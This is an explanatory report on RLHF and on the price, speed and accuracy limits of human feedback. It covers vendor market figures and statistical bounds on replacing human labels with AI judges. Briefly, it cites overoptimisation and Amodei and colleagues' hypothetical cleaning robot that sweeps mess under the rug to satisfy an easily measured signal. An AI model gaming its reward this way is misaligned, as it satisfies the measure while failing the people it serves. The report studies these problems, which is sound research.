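# Human labour as a bottleneck for AI alignment: the cost and speed of human feedback, and the search for substitutes

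## How human feedback trains AI models, and where it runs short

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model to produce answers that people judge to be good. Developers of language models use it for alignment, the task of getting a model to behave as its makers and users intend. People compare the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and the developers then train the first model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. The method depends on people, who charge for their work, need time to judge answers, and cannot always tell whether an answer is right. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to train models with less human judgement, or with none.

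A language model is first trained to predict text, which does not make it an assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) illustrates this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has had only this initial training, supplied George W. Bush and then continued into unrelated web text about gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, answered in two sentences and stopped. Developers call this further training post-training, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is now one part of it.

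Reinforcement learning adjusts a system to increase a numerical reward. In a video game, the reward can be the score, but most of what people want from an assistant has no score, which makes the reward hard to specify. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) attributed part of this difficulty to users understanding their own goals only implicitly. Someone can tell which of two letters of condolence is better without being able to write a formula for a good one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses this ability to recognise good work.

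### From a pair of answers to a trained model

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI set out what became the standard method. They turned the language model GPT-3 into an assistant, InstructGPT, with the help of about 40 contractors. Before collecting comparisons between answers, they had the contractors write good answers and trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts.

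A judge sees a prompt and at least two answers to it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human opinions on the output of many language models. A user asked who the president of South Africa is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another answered that it was Cyril Ramaphosa as of the model's last update, and advised the user to check a recent source. The judge preferred the second answer. The record of that choice is called a preference label. It does not show how much better the judge found the chosen answer, or whether the judge preferred it for its accuracy, caution or length.

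From many such labels the developers train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The link between numbers and choices is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, the probability that a judge prefers A to B is the logistic function of the difference:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

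If the reward model gives the Ramaphosa answer 2 and the Zuma answer 1, the formula puts the chance that a judge prefers the Ramaphosa answer at 73%. With a difference of 2 the chance is 88%, and with equal rewards it is 50%. Rewards of 12 and 11 would also give 73%, because the formula uses only the difference. Chess ratings work the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings predicting the result.

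Training adjusts the reward model to make the labels people gave as probable as possible. For each label, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the judge's choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the judge chose Ramaphosa and 1.31 if the judge chose Zuma, so a surprising label moves the scores more than an expected one. To get more comparisons from each sitting, Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank 4 to 9 answers to each of 33,000 prompts, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt.

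Reinforcement learning is the last stage. The assistant answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm changes the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Because the reward model is imperfect, training hard against it can raise the score while the answers get worse (overoptimisation). To limit this, the developers subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the assistant's answers move away from those it would have given before this stage.

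On prompts from OpenAI's customers, judges preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model, trained with human labels, to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

### Scores for answers that nobody has read

No person takes part in the last stage. Ouyang and colleagues ran it on 31,000 prompts without human labels, and the reward model alone scored about 256,000 answers. The reward model is thus already a substitute for human judgement. It supplies extrapolated feedback, a training signal for unjudged cases that is inferred from human judgements of other cases.

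Multiplication puts the number of answers the contractors ranked in that project at between 132,000 and 297,000, about as many as the reward model scored in the last stage. But the reward model still had to extrapolate, because every answer it scored was new and came from a model that was changing as it trained. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes a similar arrangement, in which the developers reused the prompts from their human comparisons and had the assistant write new answers for the preference model to score.

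A reward model can also predict the choices of people who didn't label its training data. Ouyang and colleagues split their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by contractors in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by contractors in the group left out, compared with 50% for guessing. The drop was small, although all the contractors came through the same hiring process.

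Researchers were using a small number of human judgements to score a large amount of behaviour before the method was applied to chatbots. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used it for Atari games and simulated robots. Each agent (a program that acts in an environment) needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and paying someone to watch all of it would have been too expensive. Instead, contractors saw pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the one in which better things happened. A reward model learned from their choices while the agent trained to score highly on it.

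People judged less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. For the Atari games, the share works out to about 0.55%, since 5,500 comparisons of two 25-step clips cover 275,000 of the 50 million steps. On the simulated robots, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match agents that had access to the true reward. Results on Atari were more mixed. The researchers also taught a simulated robot to do backflips, for which they had no reward function, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time.

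Human labour was cheap at these quantities. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels took about five hours of work, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing. They concluded that there was little to gain from reducing the number of labels further. That conclusion was fair for two-second clips of a video game, which almost anyone can judge in a few seconds, but it does not apply to a legal memo or a long computer program.

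### Price, speed and ability

Human judgement is a bottleneck for alignment if its scarcity limits how well an assistant behaves, so that more computing power or a larger model would not help without more or better labels. It can be scarce because it is expensive, because it is slow, or because the judges lack the necessary ability, and solving one of these problems may not help with the others.

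Price is the simplest limit on human feedback. Lambert recalls that after ChatGPT's release, some companies could afford to spend roughly $100,000 to $1 million on preference data, but groups working in the open could not. Cheaper labels, or a method that needs fewer of them, would ease this limit.

Speed matters because the model changes during training, and old labels describe what it used to do. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start, an agent trained to play Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it repeated the same volley endlessly. Labels had to keep arriving as the agent developed, but contractors supplied them at an uneven rate, which the researchers suspected had hurt some of their results. A developer can speed up labelling to a point by hiring more people to work in parallel, but each new kind of task still requires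 someone to write instructions and train the judges, who then have to read the answers.

Human feedback also falls short when judges cannot tell which output is better. In the 2017 experiments, the agent never learned to beat the first level of the game Qbert from human feedback, and Christiano and colleagues suggested this might be because short clips of Qbert are confusing and hard to evaluate. If so, the problem was the contractors' ability to compare the clips, rather than their cost or speed. The same problem arises when a judge has to compare two mathematical proofs and can follow neither. More judges of the same ability would only add more guesses, or worse, more votes for whichever proof looks more polished. A developer can pay for experts, which makes the problem one of price again, but only as long as there are experts who can do the judging. Beyond that, the judge needs help, or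 the developer needs a check that does not depend on the judge.

### The origin of "scalable oversight"

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) raised this worry a year before these experiments. It listed five research problems about accidents in machine learning, including what to do when the right objective is too expensive to evaluate often. The paper called this problem "scalable supervision" in the abstract and "scalable oversight" in the body, and the second name stuck.

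Amodei and colleagues used the example of a robot that cleans offices. It should throw away candy wrappers but put aside a stray cellphone. Asking people whether they have lost anything would settle the doubtful cases, but the robot cannot keep asking. The best measure of its work might be how happy the user would be after spending a few hours inspecting the result in detail. Nobody has that much time for every training example, so the designer uses signals that are easier to measure, such as whether there is visible dirt on the floor. These don't quite match what the user cares about, and a robot trained on visible dirt could do well by sweeping the mess under the rug. Amodei and colleagues described the danger as "bad extrapolations from limited samples". They suggested training in which the agent sees its true reward only on a small fraction of occasions, perhaps 10%, and learns which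 easily measured signals predict it and when those signals can be trusted.

The 2016 account is about price and speed, and it assumes that a person with enough time would reach the right verdict. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman et al., 2022) defined scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. Under that definition, a few hours spent checking a result might not be enough for a person to judge it correctly. More recent papers often cite the older source for the newer meaning. For example, *The Oversight Game* (2025) and *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) both cite the 2016 paper for the problem of systems whose abilities exceed those of their human evaluators.

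The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) lists the high cost of frequent human evaluation and the difficulty of evaluating complex work as separate challenges. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives both definitions of scalable oversight, and reports no known literature on how human oversight could keep up with large volumes of AI output. The broad definition is more useful here. It covers methods meant to keep supervision accurate when people cannot check every output, or cannot check it without help.

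### Noise and bias

Cheaper or faster labels are not worth having if they are wrong in a harmful way. Label errors are of two kinds: noise, which varies from label to label and averages out as labels accumulate, and bias, which runs in a consistent direction and is not removed by collecting more labels from the same source.

Any two of the contractors who labelled data for InstructGPT agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Some of the disagreement reflects real differences of taste, and some is noise from slips and hasty reading. Christiano and colleagues had allowed for such slips in their formula by assuming that a judge answers at random 10% of the time. Such a judge still picks a clearly better answer over a clearly worse one 95% of the time, so a few dozen labels are enough to show which is better.

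OpenAI told the contractors labelling its training data to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. In the final evaluations it reversed the order, because truthfulness and harmlessness were, in the researchers' words, "what we really care about". During training, a contractor who followed the instructions carefully would prefer an answer that did everything the user asked but contained a false claim over one that was accurate but less useful. Other careful contractors would make the same choice, so the labels were biased relative to what the researchers wanted. Buying more of them would only have trained the reward model to reproduce that bias more closely.

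A substitute for human feedback that makes more random errors than a person may still be worth using if it is cheap enough to use in bulk. A consistent bias is harder to correct.

### What can stand in for human labels

The most direct substitute for human feedback is AI feedback, in which a language model rather than a person compares or scores the answers. Its main purpose is to make feedback cheaper and faster.

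People can also write principles instead of labels. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, an AI model applies these principles to produce the feedback. A rubric is a narrower list of criteria that a person or an AI judge uses to score an answer.

For some tasks, a program can check a model's output automatically, for example by running code against tests or comparing a mathematical result with a known answer. Training on such verifiable rewards is the newest of the main kinds of post-training that Lambert describes.

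Other proposals keep the human judge but add support, which may help when a task is too hard for the judge to evaluate alone. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides and a person decides between them. Iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling split an evaluation that is too hard for a person into smaller ones that a person can manage. In process supervision, the judge checks each step of the reasoning, with or without checking the final result.

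Weak-to-strong training uses labels from a less capable supervisor to train a more capable model, without trying to improve the supervisor's judgement. The hope is that the model will learn what the supervisor was trying to teach and not the supervisor's mistakes. Related methods start from a small number of good labels and rely on the model to generalise from easy cases that people can check to hard cases that they cannot.

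## Market records: what human feedback costs and how long it takes

According to Lambert, a human preference label cost about $1 or more in 2026, and sometimes over $10 per prompt, while an AI label costs less than one cent. The human label is therefore at least a hundred times as expensive, and more than a thousand times at the top of his range. His example of an AI judge is GPT-4o, a model from 2024. A newer judge that reasons at length before choosing may cost more per label, but its price would have to rise a hundredfold to match the cheapest human label.

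Human labels were once about as cheap as AI labels are now. Christiano and colleagues' 2017 estimate for judging video-game clips works out to 0.7 cents a label. The price has since risen because answers take longer to judge and developers want better-qualified people to judge them.

### From crowd workers to specialists

Developers have been moving to more expensive kinds of worker. Lambert treats the cost of human labour as roughly constant, which may hold for a given kind. *How AI Labs Are Hiring People to Train Models* (Lu, 2025), a guide from the recruiting company Pin, gave a range from $15 an hour for entry-level annotators to more than $500 for subject experts. In October 2026 recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for attorneys, $170 for specialists in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers, according to *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models*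 (PYMNTS, 2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. Experts now make up 30% of the participants on Prolific, a British platform for data work.

Rates like $400 make headlines because they are unusual. AITraining.jobs' job-board listing *Sr. Full-Stack Software Engineer at micro1, $50–$100/hr* is a better guide to ordinary specialist pay. It reports a median rate of $65 an hour for open roles in evaluating code, with a typical range of $35 to $140. Work outside the professions can also pay well. The data company micro1 says it pays $50 to $90 an hour for annotating videos of robots, according to Ámbito's *Ali Ansari y Micro1*.

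Developers usually buy this work through vendors, which recruit the judges and charge more than they pay them. Mercor, a large San Francisco vendor, reportedly pays its workers 60–70% of what it bills, according to Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*, again relaying Bloomberg. If other vendors do the same, the worker receives about 65 cents for a $1 label, which covers 2.6 minutes at $15 an hour. The worker's share of a $10 label covers six minutes of a programmer's time at $65 an hour, or less than a minute of an attorney's at $400. Lambert's prices therefore fit quick judgements by annotators or programmers, but a long judgement by a lawyer costs far more.

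### What 100,000 comparisons would cost

Suppose a developer wants 100,000 comparisons, each judged once. The table assumes that workers receive 65% of the bill, and that it takes a few minutes to compare two ordinary answers and half an hour to compare two legal memos.

| Judge | Minutes per comparison | Hours of judging | Cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI judge, under $0.01 a label | – | – | under $1,000 |
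| Entry-level annotator, $15 an hour | 2.5 | 4,167 | about $96,000 |
| Programmer, $65 an hour | 5 | 8,333 | about $830,000 |
| Attorney, $400 an hour | 30 | 50,000 | about $31 million |

The labels in the first two human rows cost about $1 and $8 each, within Lambert's range. The attorney's label costs about $308. Having a second person judge every comparison, to measure how often judges agree, would double each cost.

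The hours matter as much as the money. About 70 programmers working 20 hours a week could finish the work in the third row in six weeks, and a vendor can probably find that many. Finishing the work in the last row on the same schedule would take more than 400 attorneys competent in the area of law the memos cover.

### Why delivery takes weeks

Lambert's account of buying preference data draws on a practitioner's experience rather than a survey, but it shows which steps take time.

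A developer first has to find a vendor that will take the order. Vendors are short of qualified people and favour customers with large budgets or well-known names, so a newcomer may struggle to get data quickly. The two sides then agree on long written instructions that set priorities and cover corner cases. The developer has to book work in high-demand subjects, such as mathematics and programming, weeks ahead, because vendors plan their workforces weeks or months in advance. If the developer then realises it would be better to collect the labels later, for its next model, it cannot always postpone the work.

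The judging begins only after that. Lambert's example is a smaller contract, worth about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over six weeks. At $1 to $10 per label, that buys between 50,000 and 500,000 labels. In the early weeks, the developer inspects the labels and narrows down what it wants, and it can expect to throw out a larger share of these batches than of later ones. By week four or five, the labels should be visibly improving the model. If they aren't, the developer still has to keep collecting labels, using answers from a model it may no longer trust. Meta collected preference data for Llama 2 in 14 stages.

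Lambert also reports that vendors have repeatedly failed to deliver what they agreed to until customers threatened legal or financial action. He thinks developers probably spend millions of dollars on labels that are never used for a final model.

Hiring more judges shortens only part of this process. In the example above, 208 programmers working full time could produce all 100,000 comparisons in a week, but the developer would then have every label before it found out whether its instructions worked. Labelling in weekly batches takes longer but gives someone time to catch mistakes. An AI judge removes most of this delay, because the developer can rewrite the judge's instructions and have it label the whole set again for less than $1,000. For a team that is still working out what it wants, being able to revise and relabel this way may matter more than the saving per label.

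The time pressure applies only to preference labels, because a comparison between two answers from last month's model may already be out of date. Lambert notes that example answers written by people, which developers use earlier in training, do not depend on what the current model produces, so developers can wait for them.

### What the vendors earn

Vendors' revenue shows how much developers spend on human work, but vendors often quote gross annualised revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a year without subtracting contractors' pay. For a fast-growing company, that figure is much larger than what it has billed.

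Mercor has the best-documented figures. *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, by Weinberg and Hornstein for The Information, cites financial documents showing gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026. That was 70% more than in all of 2025, which implies about $361 million for that year. About 91% came from makers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products build on. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese account of the same reporting, says annualised revenue reached $2 billion in June. Contractors received about two-thirds of revenue, and gross margin rose from 27% in 2025 to 33% in the second quarter of 2026. Mercor therefore kept roughly $200 million of the $614 million to cover its own costs and profit.

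*Mercor*, a profile by the research firm Sacra, gives a later but less certain estimate of $3 billion in annualised gross revenue at the end of October 2026. In the summer the company had told investors to expect $2.8 billion by the end of the year, so if the estimate is right, Mercor passed its forecast two months early.

Handshake ran a job site for students and graduates for more than a decade before it began selling expert labour to AI developers. The Information's *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*, citing two people familiar with the company's finances, reports that its gross annualised revenue from AI training had reached nearly $1 billion by April 2026, up from $550 million in January and $5–10 million a year earlier. At the end of August its chief executive, Garrett Lord, also gave a figure of about $1 billion and said he could see $2 billion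 coming. Either growth slowed sharply after April or the April and August figures measure different things. Huxiu's *一家校园招聘平台，一年多出10亿美元的AI训练生意* (2026), a Chinese report on Lord's podcast interview, puts the amount left after paying experts at about $300 million.

micro1 is the smallest of the three. TechCrunch, citing a source familiar with the company's finances, reported that its gross annualised revenue went from $100 million to $500 million in eight months, with $150–200 million left after paying contractors. Inc. Russia, relaying the story, has micro1 keeping 60–70% of its gross revenue. The net figure makes sense only if that share goes to the contractors instead.

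Together, the three companies were billing at an annual rate of about $3.5 billion by the summer of 2026. If 60–70% of that went to contractors, they were receiving $2.1–2.5 billion a year. These figures exclude Surge AI and Scale AI, two large rivals. A 2025 TIME estimate, cited by Lu, provides a rough check from the buyers' side. It puts each major AI company's spending on human-made data at about $1 billion a year, so a handful of buyers of that size would be enough to support these vendors.

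Chief executives and unnamed sources supplied many of these numbers, some of them while the companies were raising money. Mercor's chief executive posted the $2 billion figure the same week that news broke of talks to double the company's valuation. Innodata, a listed company that has to publish its results, is growing fast by the standards of most industries but more slowly than the private companies claim to be. Its revenue, which comes from data annotation, model evaluation and other services, was $90.1 million in the first quarter of 2026, up 54% from a year before, according to International Business Times' *Innodata (INOD) Stock Surges 25% on Massive AI Data Wins*.

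### Working conditions and the supply of judges

Most of the workers are contractors, and the work comes in short bursts. On AITraining.jobs, half of code-evaluation roles disappear within 27.3 days of being posted. A role can close because the vendor filled it or because the customer dropped the project, so the figure doesn't measure how long people stay. But if the workers change from one project to the next, the developer has to calibrate a new group each time, and the most labels are wasted during calibration.

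The professionals are also helping to automate their own occupations. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) calls the trade both a bonanza and bleak. Hourly rates may be high partly because the work has to attract people who could earn well in their own field and who have reason to dislike its purpose.

Supply also depends on a few companies. In late March 2026, a security breach at Mercor exposed its customers and contractors to potential risks, and Meta suspended its work with the company indefinitely, according to Outlook Business. Mercor described the effect on customers' and contractors' data as "very limited". A developer in Meta's position loses access to a trained group of judges and can't replace them immediately, however much it pays.

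How working conditions affect the labels is less clear, and pay rates and revenue figures cannot settle it. Lambert lists as open questions whether paid annotators follow their instructions or their own values, and whether judging the same kind of answers day after day changes what a person prefers. If it does, many annotators' preferences could shift in the same direction and bias the labels.

### Does labelling cost more than computing?

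In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang compared the total estimated 2024 revenue of labelling companies such as Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox with the publicly reported computing cost of training leading models released that year. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. The labelling total was about 3.1 times the computing total, and Zhu and Kang concluded that human data would become the bottleneck for AI progress if the trend continued.

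The two totals do not cover the same work. Revenue covers everything the vendors sold in 2024, to any customer and for any purpose, including labels for models that were never released. The computing total covers only the final training runs of released models. Zhu and Kang acknowledge in footnotes that they left out the research that comes before a final run and the cost of building data centres. They give no figure for that research, but if it took more than 2.1 times as much computing as the final runs, computing was the larger expense.

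They defend the choice by saying they compare marginal costs, meaning the extra cost of training one more model once the research is done. But that comparison should also exclude the labels that developers bought for experiments or threw away. Excluding research costs from only one side makes labelling look more expensive than it was.

Zhu and Kang also report that labelling costs grew by a factor of 88 from 2023 to 2024, compared with 1.3 for computing, and say that Mercor largely drove the increase. Mercor was too small to have multiplied the total by 88. Sacra puts its annualised revenue at $34.6 million at the end of 2024, while Zhu and Kang cite about $870 million for Scale AI that year. The figure looks more like an average of the companies' separate growth rates, in which a tiny start-up counts as much as Scale AI.

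Zhu and Kang add two case studies. MiniMax-M1, a reasoning model, used about $500,000 of computing and 140,000 training samples for its reinforcement learning. At an assumed $100 per sample, human labelling would have cost $14 million, or 28 times as much as the computing. SkyRL-SQL, a model that turns questions into database queries, needed $360 of computing and 600 annotated examples, which would cost $60,000 at the same price. Developers may not have paid these amounts, because Zhu and Kang price the data as if people had labelled it and note that a developer could instead take it from another model. The result depends heavily on the assumed $100. At $1 per sample, the low end of Lambert's range, MiniMax-M1's data would cost $140,000, less than its computing. But that price is for choosing between two answers, and a hard problem with a checked solution takes much more work.

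Their comparison can be confused with one by Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*. Kandpal and Raffel estimated what it would have cost to pay people to write from scratch all the training text for 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. Even at low assumed wages, this would have cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the models. The text came from books, academic papers, code and social media, and most of the people who wrote it received nothing from the developers. Kandpal and Raffel argue that developers owe something for this labour. Their estimate is of the value of existing text and is irrelevant to whether a developer can afford 100,000 new preference labels.

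The records support a narrower claim than Zhu and Kang's. Developers spend billions of dollars a year on human work, and for a small project with cheap computing, expert labels can easily be the largest item in the budget. For the largest developers, we can't tell whether human work or computing costs more until someone counts their spending on research computing. Inc. Russia mentions researchers who think spending on training data could one day equal spending on computing, which suggests they believe it is still lower.

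### Why spending on people rose as AI labels became cheap

Vendors of human feedback have grown several times over in a year. If an AI judge could do their work at a hundredth of the price, they should be shrinking. AI labels have clearly not replaced human work in general, but the growth could have several causes, with different implications for alignment.

Vendors tend to explain it by pointing to harder tasks. Lord argues that each generation of models needs more complex tasks than the last, because developers have to find where the new model fails. People who can mark a first-year law exam are no use once the model passes it. The spread of specialist rates fits this explanation, although Lord has a commercial interest in it as a supplier of specialists. Higher rates also mean that spending can rise without people doing any more judging. Contractors' share of Mercor's revenue for the first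 half of 2026, about $410 million, would pay for 6.3 million hours at $65 an hour but only 2.4 million at $170.

Human and AI labels may also be complements, in which case cheaper AI labels would raise the demand for human ones. If a doctor writes a rubric for medical answers, an AI judge can apply it to a hundred thousand of them, so the rubric is worth more when the judge is cheaper. Lambert describes research in which the best results came from sending difficult cases to people and the rest to an AI judge. He adds that AI judges now do much of the scoring in evaluations, while people still have to create the tests and the reference answers.

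The vendors combine human labour with AI. Handshake is developing automated graders, including one called Gandalf. Mercor says it spends three times as much on running AI models as on employees' salaries, according to PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026). Those salaries cover its own staff, about 400 people in July, but not its contractors. Using more of both would be consistent with AI complementing human labour, but also with the early stages of replacement, when a company still needs people to build and check the system that will take over their work.

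A third explanation is that much of the new money has little to do with alignment. For example, Handshake's customers want a model to do a petroleum engineer's job, so they need someone who has done that job to reconstruct the files, software and decisions involved, and to write tasks with checkable results. micro1 offered $12.5 million for part of the operating data of Spirit Airlines, a bankrupt carrier. *micro1 commits $1bn to company data for AI agents, financed by Citi* (Constantin, 2026) reports that micro1 has since committed $1 billion over 12 months to buying data from companies to train agents. Because data that makes models more capable is a different product from preference labels about whether an answer is honest or considerate, vendors' revenue could keep rising even if developers stopped buying such labels.

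The available accounts cannot fully separate these explanations, because they do not break revenue down by type of work. Harder tasks and a shift towards teaching new skills would both raise specialist pay. Testing whether human and AI labels are complements would require data on a developer's orders for human labels before and after it adopted an AI judge. Vendors' descriptions of what they sell do favour the third explanation for the fastest-growing part of the market, so their revenue cannot be treated as spending on alignment.

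Lambert reports that AI-written text has mostly replaced human writing for the example answers used in training, because current models write better answers than most people can at scale, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems. For preference labels, academic studies find that AI labels perform about as well as human ones, yet the leading companies still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage. Human labels may give finer control over how a product behaves, but Lambert says that nobody has studied this. The companies may also know something the academic tests miss, or they may keep buying human labels out of caution.

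Vendors expect to earn more from each dollar of sales. micro1 earns a gross margin of 80–90% on ready-made datasets that it can sell to several customers, and it has begun generating some data automatically, such as descriptions of videos. Mercor forecasts that its gross margin will rise from 33% to 46% next year and to 56% by 2030, which it attributes to larger scale and a changing mix of business. If contractors remain its main cost, their share of revenue would fall from about two-thirds to 44% by 2030. Mercor would then need about 50% more sales to keep total contractor pay the same.

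## Statistical theory: how many human labels an AI judge can save

An AI label costs at most a hundredth as much as a human one. But the AI judge may be biased, and a developer can find out only by having people label some of the same answers. Statistical theory provides a way to combine the two kinds of label and a limit on how many human labels this can save. Most of this theory concerns evaluation, where the aim is to estimate a model's average score, such as the share of its answers that are correct. The theory for training is newer and rests on stronger assumptions.

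### Correcting AI scores with a small human sample

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines a large sample of AI scores with a small sample of answers that both people and the AI judge have scored. The method uses the small sample to estimate the AI judge's average bias, then subtracts that bias from the average AI score in the large sample. Suppose an AI judge passes 66% of 10,000 answers. On 900 other answers, it passes 65% and people pass 60%. The estimated bias is five percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 61%.

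In the notation of Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, N answers have only an AI score and n answers have both:

estimate = (average AI score on the N answers) + (average of human score minus AI score on the n answers)

The human score counts as the truth. If both samples are random draws from the same pool of answers, the AI judge's average error enters the two terms with opposite signs and cancels out. The variance of the estimate, which measures how much it would change from one draw to another, is:

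variance = Var(AI score)/N + Var(AI score − human score)/n

Buying more AI labels shrinks the first term to almost nothing. The second term depends on the number of human labels and on how closely the two scores match. If the judge is poor, the differences vary more than the human scores do, and the developer would have been better off ignoring the AI. A refinement avoids this by taking a weighted average of the corrected estimate and the plain average of the human scores. With the best weight, the variance is:

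variance = (Var(human score)/n) × (1 − ρ² × N/(N + n))

Here ρ is the correlation between AI and human scores, which is 1 if they always match and 0 if the AI score gives no information about the human one. Dividing n by the last bracket gives the effective number of human labels, which is how many would be needed for the same precision without any AI. When N is much larger than n, this number is about n/(1 − ρ²).

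If an AI judge's labels have a correlation of 0.5 with human labels, they can increase the effective number of human labels by a third. A correlation of 0.7 nearly doubles that number, and 0.9 multiplies it by 5.3. These are upper limits, however many AI labels are added. A multiplier of 100, which would match the difference in price between human and AI labels, would require a correlation of about 0.995.

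### Dividing a $1,000 budget

Suppose a human label costs $1, an AI label costs $0.01, and the correlation is 0.7. The table compares four ways to spend $1,000. Its last column gives the typical (root-mean-square) error in percentage points when the true score is 50%. The last row assumes that the AI judge scores answers five points too high on average and that nobody corrects for it.

| Spending | Human labels | AI labels | Effective human labels | Typical error |
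|---|---|---|---|---|
| All human | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 1.6 points |
| $900 human, $100 AI | 900 | 10,000 | about 1,635 | 1.2 points |
| $500 human, $500 AI | 500 | 50,000 | about 970 | 1.6 points |
| All AI, uncorrected | 0 | 100,000 | about 100 | 5.0 points |

Moving a tenth of the budget to AI labels is worth as much as 635 extra human labels. The best split is close to this one, at about $920 for people and $80 for AI. Moving half the budget is slightly worse than using no AI at all, because the extra 40,000 AI labels barely reduce the variance and the developer has given up 400 human labels to pay for them. (The correction also needs an AI score for each answer that people label. Taking that $9 out of the AI budget lowers 1,635 to about 1,624.)

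In the last row, random error is only 0.16 points, so the developer would report a seemingly precise score of about 55% when the true score is 50%. A sample of 100 human labels also has a typical error of about 5 points, and it costs $100. Uncorrected AI labels would be more accurate than 1,000 human labels only if their bias were below about 1.6 points, and the developer would need human labels to check that.

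The result is sensitive to the correlation. If the correlation is 0.5 instead of 0.7, the $900 and $100 split gives about 1,168 effective labels. If it is below about 0.33, the split is worse than spending the whole $1,000 on human labels.

### The factor-two limit

A correlation of 0.7 is close to the best a developer can expect when evaluating a new model at least as good as the judge. Dorner and colleagues proved that if the judge is right at least half the time, but no more often than the model it evaluates, ρ² cannot exceed 0.5. The multiplier therefore cannot exceed two, however many AI labels the developer collects.

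The proof uses three numbers: the share b of the model's answers that are correct, the probability p that the judge accepts a correct answer, and the probability q that it rejects an incorrect one. The judge agrees with the truth at a rate of bp + (1 − b)q, and the theorem assumes this rate is no higher than b. With b and the agreement rate fixed, the squared correlation is largest when q takes its smallest or largest possible value.

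- If q = 0, the judge passes every incorrect answer, and ρ² is at most 1/9.
- If q = 1, the judge catches every incorrect answer, so all its mistakes are correct answers that it fails. When the agreement rate is above two-thirds, ρ² is largest if the judge makes exactly as many mistakes as the model, and it then equals 1 − 1/(2b). This approaches 1/2 as the model approaches perfection. At lower agreement rates, ρ² is at most 1/4.

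Even the best case is disappointing. For example, if a model gets 10 of 100 questions wrong and the judge also makes 10 mistakes, the judge at best marks all 10 wrong answers as wrong, along with 10 correct ones. Half of the answers it marks as wrong are then correct, and only a person can tell which half. Here ρ² is 0.44 and the multiplier is 1.8.

Dorner and colleagues showed that no unbiased method working from the same random samples of yes-or-no scores has a lower variance than prediction-powered inference with the best weight. Their proof uses the Cramér–Rao bound, a general limit on the precision of unbiased estimates.

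The limit rises gradually as the judge improves. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the multiplier can be at most four. To replace nine out of ten human labels, the judge must make at most a fifth as many mistakes as the model, and even that would not guarantee the saving. A developer can meet this condition when evaluating a small model with a much better one. This is harder for a new flagship model, because a better judge may not exist.

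### Results on MMLU and MT-Bench

Dorner and colleagues measured the correlations for real models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They treated one model's answers as the answer key, scored other models against it, and compared the results with scores from the correct key. The multiplier was below two, and often well below, in every case except when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. It was below two even when GPT-4 judged the weaker Llama 3 70B.

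GPT-4 served as the judge on MT-Bench, where experts had compared pairs of answers from six chatbots. The multiplier came close to two for some chatbots but never reached it.

Letting the judge express uncertainty helped a little. When Llama 3.1 405B gave a probability for each MMLU answer instead of choosing one, the multiplier rose for every model. It stayed below two for Claude 3.5, which was stronger than the judge, and slightly exceeded two for Llama 3 70B. Dividing MMLU into its 57 subjects also made little difference. The multiplier was below two in every subject when GPT-4 judged the stronger Claude, and above two in only six when Claude judged GPT-4.

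All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the measured multipliers are out of date. The theorem's limit still applies, because it depends only on how the judge compares with the model that developers want to evaluate, and both kinds of model have improved since then.

### Why high agreement does not guarantee correct rankings

An AI judge's rate of agreement with people is a poor guide to how many human labels it can save, though developers often cite it to justify using the judge. If 95% of a model's answers are good, a judge that passes 95% of answers at random will agree with the truth 90.5% of the time. Because its verdicts are random, they have zero correlation with the truth and save no human labels.

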